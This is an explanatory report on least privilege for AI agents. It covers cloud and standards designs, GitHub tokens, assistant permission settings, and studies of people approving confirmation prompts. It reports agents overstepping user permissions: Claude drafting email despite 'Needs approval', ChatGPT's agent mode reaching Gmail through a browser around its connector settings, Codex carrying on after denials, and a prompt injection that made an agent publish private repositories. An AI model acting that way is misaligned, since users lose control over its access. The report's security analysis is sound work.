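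Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose. The identity should be stable, since creating a new one for every task would make agents harder to manage, but its permissions should be temporary. Microsoft also wants each downstream service to check the agent's role and scope on every call, instead of relying on the software in front of it to have done so. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation across several companies' servers.

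AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* explains where to set each limit on an agent in Amazon's cloud. The service identity, which is the account the agent runs under, should carry the broad limits, including a maximum that holds even if someone later changes the agent's policies. The transaction layer covers a single call or task, for which AWS recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and grant only the permissions the task requires. The user layer carries the identity of the person the agent is acting for, so that the service holding the data can apply that person's permissions too. AWS also gives the agent its own entry in the organisation's directory, separate from the account it runs under.

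The layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. In AWS's product for connecting agents to tools, each gateway runs under one role that must have every permission its connected tools need, so the role is broader than any single call requires. If the gateway passes along the user's identity, a service can still refuse an operation that the role permits but the user isn't allowed to perform.

Standards bodies are working on similar designs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs to identify itself to other programs. It requires each agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, and it calls permanent API keys an "antipattern". It also forbids giving the language model access to the credentials, since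 a prompt injection could cause the model to reveal them. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor.

The draft does not cover the hardest part, which is turning an agent's task into a list of required permissions. Kasselman and colleagues say that the task usually arrives in ordinary language and that some planning step should do the conversion, but they leave the method outside the scope of their specification. Another proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have identified the particular agent when a host requests the user's authorisation, but that draft has expired. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to handle chains of agents.

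NIST is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions, including how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of them and still invites comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence".) NIST plans to publish a practical guide eventually. The project will start with agents inside organisations, so it won't initially cover an assistant that someone connects to a personal mailbox. In a post based on the comments, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

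### How much access goes unused

Organisations have rarely achieved least privilege even without agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis of several cloud platforms in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they had. The figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, via a March 2023 blog post by Joy Chik announcing new features of Microsoft's identity software. Because Microsoft sells that software, it had a commercial interest in showing that customers manage permissions badly.

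Parkinson and colleagues also report that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, a figure from a security study that Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. These workflows are automated jobs, such as testing new code whenever a programmer submits it. The figure counts workflows with any excess privilege, so it doesn't measure how large the excess was. Neither figure measures AI agents, and both are at least three years old. They do suggest that agents given the same permissions as an organisation's existing accounts would often have more access than they need.

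Silverlock notes that an unused permission may still be needed for a rare recovery procedure, and that a repeatedly refused request may come from an attacker rather than a legitimate need. His design therefore uses activity records to propose changes, which a person reviews. AWS offers a tool that drafts narrower policies from records of past use. This approach should work well for the nightly finance agent, which does much the same thing each time, but less well for a general assistant.

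Excess permissions often go unnoticed because most people never use them, but agents may use them. A 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### Forty tools to summarise some issues

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, the project folder where programmers keep code and its history. This task needs two tools, both read-only. But the user connected the assistant with a classic personal access token, an older kind of credential, with the `repo` scope. The token lets the assistant call about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on any repository the user can open. In a reported incident, a malicious instruction caused an agent with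 this broad access to publish private repositories.

GitHub offers several ways to reduce this access. GitHub (2025) introduced a setting that restricts its MCP server to named tools, so the user could offer the agent only the two it needs. The agent could then only read issues, though still in any of her repositories. A fine-grained token is a newer type of credential that limits access to chosen repositories and operations, so she could create one that lets the agent only read, and only in the repository she wants summarised. According to Parkinson and colleagues, such a token would have prevented the incident.

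| Setup | What the agent can do | Where | Next task: fix a failing build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with `repo` | About 40 tools, 16 able to write | Every repository the user can access | Works |
| Same token, two named tools | Read issues | Every repository the user can access | Fails until she adds tools |
| Fine-grained token | Read | One repository | Fails until she changes the token |

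The fine-grained token is no longer enough when the user asks the agent to fix a failing build, because that requires changing code. The next task may involve another repository. She can widen the token each time, but if she never narrows it again, its access will come to resemble the classic token's. She can create a new token for every task, which is safer but means predicting what the agent will need before it has looked at the problem. Or she can go back to the classic token, which works for all of these tasks.

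Fine-grained tokens are safer than classic ones but can be more awkward to use. GitHub (2026) explains that its MCP server reads a classic token's scopes and hides any tools the token can't use. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses calls that exceed the token's permissions. The agent may therefore attempt operations that fail, and the user may respond by granting more access. AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after such errors without investigating them.

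Software could create narrow tokens automatically. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a GitHub App, an application with its own identity on GitHub, can already obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. They propose a privilege budget to discourage an agent from asking for too much access. But the program requesting the token still has to work out which repositories and permissions the task needs.

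When a user connects through OAuth instead of creating a token herself, GitHub's remote server requests further scopes when an operation needs them. She no longer has to predict which scopes the task will need, but she has to answer a request in the middle of it. GitHub also groups its tools into toolsets, and by default it turns on those for repositories, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to code). A user who only wants summaries of issues could turn off all but the issues toolset. The server would then offer the agent fewer tools, but the token would still carry the same permissions.

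## What a data-source switch controls

Consumer assistants have a data-source switch, which connects or disconnects a whole source of data, such as a mailbox or a photo library. It is similar to GitHub's toolsets but broader. Scope configuration, meaning settings that limit what an agent can reach, is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found that 16 used scope configuration and 15 asked for approval while the agent was running.

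Two switches with the same label can have different effects. One "Gmail" switch may only let the agent read mail, while another may also let it send mail. Turning a switch off may remove what the agent has already read, or it may only prevent further reading. The user has to learn this separately for each product, usually from a help page.

### Google: one choice for mail, calendar and files

Personal Intelligence is a feature of Gemini, Google's assistant, that answers questions using data from the user's other Google apps. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president responsible for Gemini, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size. Gemini found the specifications and suggested all-weather tyres based on the family's road trips in Google Photos. It then read the van's licence plate from a photograph and identified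 the exact model by searching Gmail. This is a good argument for broad access, because he could hardly have picked out the right photograph and email to share while queuing.

Connecting apps is off by default. A user can turn it on by tapping "Connect all" or "Choose apps". In March 2026, Google listed four choices under "Choose apps": Google Workspace, Google Photos, Search services and YouTube. Workspace includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive, so a user who wants help with the landlord's message and the resulting appointment also has to connect her Drive files. "Search services" likewise combines saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping.

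She can also turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, although Gemini can still use whatever came up earlier in that chat. The feature is off by default until she connects an app. After that, every new chat starts with it on, even if she turned it off in the previous one.

Information that Gemini retrieved from an app may remain in past chats after the user disconnects the app. Google tells users who want to remove that information to delete those chats and also disconnect the app. If they only delete the chats, Gemini can retrieve the information again from the app. If they instead delete the original item, such as an email, Gemini's answers may not reflect the deletion for several days.

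### Windows: six folders at a time

Windows 11 has a setting for agents that work on the user's computer by clicking, typing and opening files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the setting is off by default and that only an administrator can turn it on. Once on, it applies to everyone who uses the computer, so an administrator of a shared family computer who turns it on does so for the whole family.

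The setting gives each agent its own Windows account and a separate desktop session. The agent therefore has its own row in the access matrix, as each app does on a phone. But the agent starts with more access than a phone app does. It can use any program installed for all users and open any folder that all signed-in users can open. It can also get read and write access to six of the user's personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

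In the first preview, the only way to keep an agent out of those six folders was to turn off the whole feature. After criticism in late 2025, Microsoft added a consent dialog and a settings page for each agent. The user can now choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for one agent without affecting the others.

Her choice still covers reading and writing in all six folders. If she lets an agent sort the holiday photographs in Pictures, she also lets it change the tax returns in Documents. In the same guide, Microsoft sets out the principle that agents' privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The company calls the feature a preview and promises more granular controls before general release.

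### Claude and ChatGPT: services, tools and levels of risk

A Claude user can turn each connector on or off for one conversation, and can set each tool within a connector to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic sorts the tools into types such as read-only and write/delete, so a user can let Claude search mail but not send it. In a workplace, an owner can impose such limits on everyone, and employees can't loosen them.

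An owner can also widen access. Normally each employee has to sign in to a service before Claude can use it on her behalf. With a feature called auto-connect, the owner authorises a connector once for the whole organisation, and employees inherit the access when they first log in. An employee might then have a connected source that she didn't choose to connect.

"Tool access" is another Claude setting that looks like a permission but only controls when Claude loads its connectors. Its options are "Auto", "Always available" and "On demand". Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* (2026) explains that the setting matters because loading many connectors at once uses up space in the conversation. Under "On demand", Claude searches for the connector it needs and loads it itself, though a cautious user might choose this option expecting Claude to wait for her request. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted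 that users would make this kind of mistake when a control doesn't match their idea of what they are protecting.

ChatGPT groups actions by risk. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the available levels can include "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". The user can set a default level and a different one for a single connected account, for example to treat a work calendar more strictly than a personal one. OpenAI gives examples of actions that may need extra review, such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something. It publishes no full list of low-risk actions, so a user who allows them is partly trusting OpenAI's judgement of risk.

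Broad approvals in either product can cover much more than the user had in mind. Someone who chooses "Always Allow" for a tool that sends email is probably thinking of the message on her screen. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a proposal for finer consent in MCP, points out that this choice approves every future message, to any recipient and with any attachment.

The credential behind these settings may also allow more than the settings do. Google's consent screen lets a user leave some requested permissions unticked, but ChatGPT then won't complete the connection, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells her to go back and select all of them. She can connect fewer Google apps, but for each one she has to approve everything ChatGPT requests and then rely on ChatGPT to stay within her settings. Similarly, Anthropic notes that Google's consent screen for Claude's Gmail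 connection mentions permission to send email. If the user later blocks sending, Anthropic's software enforces the block, but Google's servers would still accept a request to send.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT requests only the Google scopes needed for the actions a workplace administrator has enabled. An administrator who disables sending before anyone connects can therefore keep the sending scope out of new tokens, unless another enabled action needs it. Permissions that employees granted earlier have to be handled separately in Google's own settings.

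A connection can also stay in use when nobody is chatting. Eligible ChatGPT users can create a task that starts whenever new mail arrives, or only when mail arrives from a particular sender or with a particular subject line. This condition affects only when the task starts, and once running, the task has the Gmail connection's full access.

| | Google Personal Intelligence | Windows 11 agentic features | Claude connectors | ChatGPT apps |
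|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one unit of permission? | A group of apps; Gmail, Calendar and Drive count as one | Six personal folders together, for one agent | One service, and within it one tool or type of tool | One connected account, and within it a level of risk |
| Does it separate reading from acting? | No | No | Yes | Yes, with "Allow read actions" |
| How long does it last? | Until the user disconnects the group; she can also turn it off for one chat | Until she changes it; "Ask every time" brings a new request whenever the agent needs the folders | The connection lasts until she disconnects it; the on/off toggle applies to one conversation | Until she changes it; "Allow once" covers one action |
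| Can she revoke it? | Yes | Yes, for one agent or by turning off the feature | Yes, in Claude or in her Google account | Yes, by disconnecting the account; a stricter level does not revoke access |
| What happens to data already read? | It can stay in past chats until she deletes them | Microsoft's guide does not address this | It stays with the chat until she deletes the chat | It can stay in chats, saved files and memories after she disconnects |

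The last row matters most to someone who connects a mailbox briefly and then changes her mind. Disconnecting stops further reading but doesn't delete what the assistant has already copied. With ChatGPT, she would have to check her conversations and saved memories separately. If she deletes a conversation, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it or must keep it for legal or security reasons.

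### What happened when researchers tried the settings

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) checked what five products did in practice: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's desktop agent Codex. They did most of this work in late May and early June 2026.

For each product, the researchers created a new account in a clean environment, looked through the menus and granted a few permissions. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then asked for tasks the agent should have been able to do, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the requests in a fresh session under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the permission and asked again to see whether the agent failed.

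Claude created an email draft without asking anyone, even though its permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Language models often describe their own workings wrongly, so the log entry is better evidence than this explanation, but both are consistent with the researchers' conclusion that a model had decided in the user's place. They reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

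A draft is a mild example because it stays in the mailbox until somebody sends it, and the paper doesn't report Claude sending mail without approval. The result still matters because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make Claude ask every time. Anthropic's help pages now mention an option that makes Claude ask before each use of a chosen tool, but the published tests don't cover it.

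Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke the agent's permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. The wording of the permission dialog suggested that starting a new task would end the permission, and new sessions did start without it. But older sessions stayed in the app's history, and the permission still applied when anyone reopened one. As far as the researchers could tell, users could remove it only through the operating system's own controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

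ChatGPT's ordinary chat had the opposite problem. It asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. OpenAI has since changed this, as the levels in its August help pages show. ChatGPT also refused to send one email that the user wanted sent, because the researchers had worded it like a prompt injection. Codex had a visible setting, off by default, that let a model review actions instead of the user. The setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have a model review file edits while she reviewed network access herself.

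Two researchers walking through five closed products can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often, and companies change these products every few weeks. The findings agree, however, with an earlier survey of 18 commercial web agents, Zhang and Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, which appeared at the CHI conference in April 2026. According to Michael and Roesner, the survey found coarse permissions, missing or deceptive revocation options, and a disconnect between what users authorise while interacting with an agent and the broader authorisation that takes effect in the system. Claude's unapproved draft and Cowork's old sessions look like further examples of these problems, so the problems are less likely to be peculiar to one company's software.

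### A second way into the same mailbox

The fifth product, ChatGPT's agent mode, gives the model control of a web browser that runs on a remote computer. Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for this browser. ChatGPT had to ask before using Gmail through its connector in ordinary chat, but in agent mode it opened Gmail in the browser and used it without asking.

This is a failure of complete mediation. The permission setting applied only to calls through the connector, so it did not stop the agent from reaching the mailbox through a browser logged in to Gmail. A user who had never connected Gmail, or had disconnected it, could reasonably believe that the assistant had no access to her mail.

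Gmail runs its own check in both cases, but on different credentials. A request through the connector arrives with a token that Google issued to ChatGPT, while a request from the browser arrives with the user's login, so it looks to Google as if she were reading her own mail. In the access matrix, the agent has its own row when it uses the connector and acts under the user's row when it uses the browser.

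Browser agents can also be subject to permissions. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes an extension that works in the user's own browser and asks before it acts. The user can allow one action or all actions on a site, though on some sites Claude has to ask every time. These permissions limit the second route, but only coarsely, since allowing all actions on Gmail's site would cover both reading and sending. They are also separate from the connector's permissions, so a user who has blocked sending in the Gmail connector has to make the same decision again for the website.

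According to OpenAI's documentation, administrators can have ChatGPT index a company's Google Drive so that it can search the files without opening them each time. OpenAI warns that restricting direct actions in an app may not restrict what ChatGPT can retrieve from synced data, and that limiting what is synced may not restrict direct actions. An administrator who turns off the action for reading Drive files might therefore leave their contents available through the index. The index also remains if an employee disconnects her own Drive account.

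A user can also give an agent access to data by copying it. If she saves a bank statement from her email, it usually goes to Downloads, which is one of the six folders in the Windows grant. An agent with that grant can then read the statement even if it has no connection to her mailbox.

A company could close some of these gaps by attaching its policy to the data instead of the tool. The host would then treat a visit to Gmail's website as a use of Gmail and apply the connector's settings to it. That seems feasible for a few well-known services. Covering the saved statement would be harder, because the software would have to track where the file came from.

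### What each size of grant exposes: an illustration

Suppose, using invented figures, that the user's mailbox holds 20,000 messages and the landlord task needs one of them. A filter sorts anything that mentions her address into a folder called "Flat", which holds 200 messages. About 400 messages in the mailbox contain something she would hate to see leaked, such as bank details or medical results, and 6 of those are in the folder. She receives 25 messages a day, and about two a week go into the folder.

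| Grant | Messages within reach | Not needed for the task | Sensitive messages within reach | Within reach after a year | Who can put text in front of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch for the whole mailbox | 20,000 | 19,999 | 400 | About 29,100 | Anyone who knows her email address |
| Limit to one folder | 200 | 199 | 6 | About 300 | Anyone who also mentions her home address |
| Single message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The landlord |

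With either of the first two grants, the agent would ordinarily search for the landlord's name, open perhaps five messages and stop. But if a stranger's message took control of the agent, it could make the agent search for "bank statement", and the grant would determine whether that search covered 20,000 messages or 200.

The folder limit reduces the number of messages the agent can read by 99%, but its protection depends on the filter that sorts mail into the folder. A stranger who knows the user's home address can get a message into the folder by mentioning it. If the filter sorted by sender instead, the stranger would have to forge the landlord's email address or take over the landlord's account, but the filter would miss a message that the landlord sent from a new email address.

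The single-message grant exposes nothing unnecessary, but the user has to do the searching, as with the file picker. Finding one message from a landlord may take ten seconds. Before asking about the tyres, Woodward would have had to find a photograph of the van and an email about its model.

None of the four products compared has a setting that limits mail access to a folder or a single message. Claude has a Google Drive picker that lets a user add one document to a chat. But the picker appears to use the same connection as the rest of the Drive connector, so picking a document tells Claude which one the user means without blocking access to the others.

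Today she can grant access to just the landlord's message by pasting it into the chat with every connector off. However, pasting can leave the text less protected from use in training. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train their models directly on data fetched from a connected Google account, but both make an exception for text the user pastes in, if her settings allow training on her chats.

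## What people do when asked to confirm

A user who has connected her whole mailbox to an agent often relies on confirmation prompts to prevent misuse. A prompt protects her only if she notices it, understands it and refuses when she should. Researchers tested these steps on phones and in web browsers more than a decade ago, and found that people ignore many warnings, but far from all.

### Phone permissions and browser warnings

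*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then showed before a user installed an app. The researchers asked 25 Android owners to find and install a coupon app while thinking aloud. Of the 24 who had installed apps before, four (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew that the page listed them, and the other ten had never noticed the list. In a separate online survey of 308 people, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

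Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. About 90% of apps showed such warnings, so seeing one was no reason for concern.

Reading the permission list didn't necessarily help people understand it. Survey respondents each answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. Some seem to have relied on the large category headings. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who chose the right answer. ChatGPT users similarly have to guess which actions count as "low-risk actions".

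About a fifth of the coffee-shop participants both knew about the permissions and understood them fairly well. Felt and colleagues hoped that such people could protect others by writing bad reviews of intrusive apps. Users can't protect each other this way when an agent asks for confirmation, because each prompt concerns a single user's files or messages and nobody else sees it.

Browser warnings did better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using statistics they had agreed to share with the browser makers. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

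| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The warnings about malicious and fake sites were nearly always correct. An SSL warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but it often results from a harmless mistake in the website's set-up. People mostly heeded the first two kinds of warning and were more willing to dismiss SSL warnings, which is fairly sensible.

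Chrome users dismissed SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested whether the warning's design was responsible. They randomly gave Chrome users one of seven versions of the warning and measured 130,754 responses. A copy of Firefox's warning reduced the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for an extra pop-up that Firefox also used, they estimated that design accounted for 12 to 20 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

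Some of the more obvious design ideas had almost no effect. Adding a drawing of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user changed the rate by about one percentage point. Requiring a second click didn't help either, since 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. The researchers suspected that Firefox's advantage came from its wording, layout or default button.

### Habituation

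Akhawe and Felt also found signs that repetition reduces attention. The most common error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. About half of the clicks through the most common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

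Psychologists call this declining response "habituation". Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues observed it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). Experiments of this kind are small, and one by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), had 25 participants.

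Less brain activity doesn't prove that someone will make a worse decision, since a person may recognise a familiar warning with less effort. Longer studies make the link between the two more convincing. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that the pattern held over a five-day working week. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings, reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed.

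The same researchers tried to remedy this with "polymorphic" warnings, which keep changing their appearance. In the field experiment, people still heeded these warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower. BYU News (2018), from the researchers' university, put the improvement at 20 percent.

Varying the appearance of an agent's prompts could also slow habituation, but it would draw as much attention to harmless prompts as to dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. If the design made people stop and look at each prompt, many would probably turn the prompts off.

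### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for approval before doing many of these things. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

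Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. This may well be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. Suppose two developers each see 1,000 prompts, two of which are dangerous. The careful developer refuses both dangerous prompts and 28 harmless ones for steps she would rather do differently. The careless developer refuses 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the careful developer stops both dangerous commands, while the careless one has only a 3% chance of stopping each.

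More generally, let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts the user refuses and *f* the share of harmless prompts she refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

When *d* is 0.002, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The approval rate is therefore a very poor measure of safety, which depends almost entirely on *c*.

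The rate also depends on how often the software repeats a question. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site after a warning but visits another nine times despite being warned about it. Firefox remembered her decision about the second site, so her click-through rate in Firefox would be 50%. Chrome asked every time, so the same behaviour would give a rate of 90%. Similarly, a developer whose agent asks before each of fifty test runs adds fifty approvals to the total. The total leaves out developers who have turned the prompts off.

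Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. It takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. They may, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A developer can reject one because it uses the wrong library or changes too many files, without having noticed any danger. Measuring *c* directly requires showing people a prompt that they ought to refuse.

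### One dangerous command

Anthropic commissioned such a study and reported it in the same August post. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because the software never ran the command shown.

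The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude's automated reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
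| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. At their average rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than 6. Perhaps these commands had less obvious signs of danger, so both the testers and the model were more likely to miss them. If so, a human reviewer can't be relied on to catch the model's mistakes.

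Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly without reading may also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which would lower the second figure even without habituation.

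The early figure is at least as troubling as the decline, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even before the session had worn them down. Some may have learned to ignore such prompts long before the study. Others may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed they could do no real damage in a test environment.

That last possibility is the study's most serious weakness. Approving the deletion of a folder is more reasonable when the folder belongs to a research firm. Browser research shows how much an artificial setting can matter. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which 80% of participants clicked through Firefox's SSL warning, and more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them. In ordinary browsing, where the warning was worded slightly differently, the click-through rate was 33%, so people heeded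 the warning about three times as often as in the laboratory. If the same ratio applied here, which is a very rough assumption, developers would still catch only about 45% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

Other features of the study may have made the testers perform better than they would in practice. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. An agent that overreaches is more likely to propose something that looks like a reasonable next step.

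Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. It didn't list the commands or report how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Without that number, the 89% is hard to judge, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. This is less of a problem for the human figure, since nobody suggests that the testers refused too much.

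Some support also comes from outside the company. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan with 113 participants, in which a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

### When developers say they look closely

Salerno and colleagues studied how software practitioners decide about such prompts in their own work. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. When asked about their attention in general, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions.

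These answers are probably too favourable. In the Android research, 57% of survey respondents claimed they had once rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed in person could give details. The practitioners were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented. Their answers are more useful for learning what makes people look closely than for estimating how many do.

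The action an agent requests matters most to how carefully people check. Most respondents (77%) said they check more carefully when it asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 31% said they take more care at work than on personal projects.

Familiarity makes people less careful. A third of participants said this had happened to them over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Deadlines have the same effect. A developer with three hours to deliver said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

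These are reasonable ways to ration attention, but a developer can only take extra care over a deletion if she has already noticed that the prompt concerns one. If the fiftieth prompt looks like the previous 49 and she has stopped reading them, she won't know that this one deserves a closer look. That may be why so many testers approved a command that anyone should have found suspicious.

When asked what they would never grant, 62% of respondents named access to sensitive data, 59% named email or other personal information, and 56% named administrator privileges. People who have already decided to refuse gain little from a prompt, which only gives them a chance to approve by mistake.

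Refusing a request may not prevent what the user objects to, either. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents normally look for another route after a denial, which is often what the user wants. But a "Deny" button doesn't show whether the user is refusing one action or its purpose. If the user in the landlord task won't let the agent email her landlord, it could add him to the calendar event instead, and the calendar service might then email him an invitation.

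Many practitioners rely on other kinds of supervision. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52% check the result at the end. Checking afterwards works well for code, because developers can restore earlier versions, but it doesn't help with an email the agent has already sent.

### Fewer prompts, clearer prompts and plans

Felt and colleagues, writing about Android, and Akhawe and Felt both recommended showing people fewer warnings. The tester study allows a rough estimate of how much this might help with agents. If the number of prompts caused the decline from 17% to 5%, and a host runs most actions without asking so that users never get past the early stage, they would refuse about 17% of the dangerous commands they see instead of 5%.

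The host would also mistake some dangerous commands for harmless ones and let them run. The user would still be better off if the host showed her at least 30% of the dangerous commands, because she would catch 17% of those, or about 5% of all dangerous commands. This standard is easy to meet, mainly because tired users catch so little. The gain is limited, since she would still approve most of the dangerous commands she saw.

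Better wording might help. Felt and colleagues advised Android's designers to describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". The browser research suggests the important information has to be in the main text. Chrome's SSL warning showed the specific error there, and people responded differently to different errors. Firefox put the details behind a link called "Technical Details", which nobody in the sample opened.

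Salerno and colleagues recommend that an agent's prompt show whether the user can undo the action, and warn more strongly when they can't. A programmer who sees only `git push --force` has to know already that it can overwrite her colleagues' work. The prompt could instead read "This will remove 12 changes by two colleagues from the shared copy." For email, it could read "Send three bank statements to an address you have never written to."

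To write such a sentence, the host has to work out what the action will do, which is easy for a recipient's address and much harder for a long script. Descriptions are safest when the host takes them from the details of the tool call rather than asking the agent, because an agent influenced by a malicious message might describe the action misleadingly. No browser experiment shows how much such descriptions would help with agents. The copy of Firefox's warning reduced click-through by 12 points, but more than half of users still clicked through it.

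Reviewing a plan takes less of the user's attention, because she makes one decision about the whole task instead of fifty about its steps. She also makes it at the start, while she is thinking about what she wants. The 39% rejection rate shows that people do reject plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in an otherwise sensible one.

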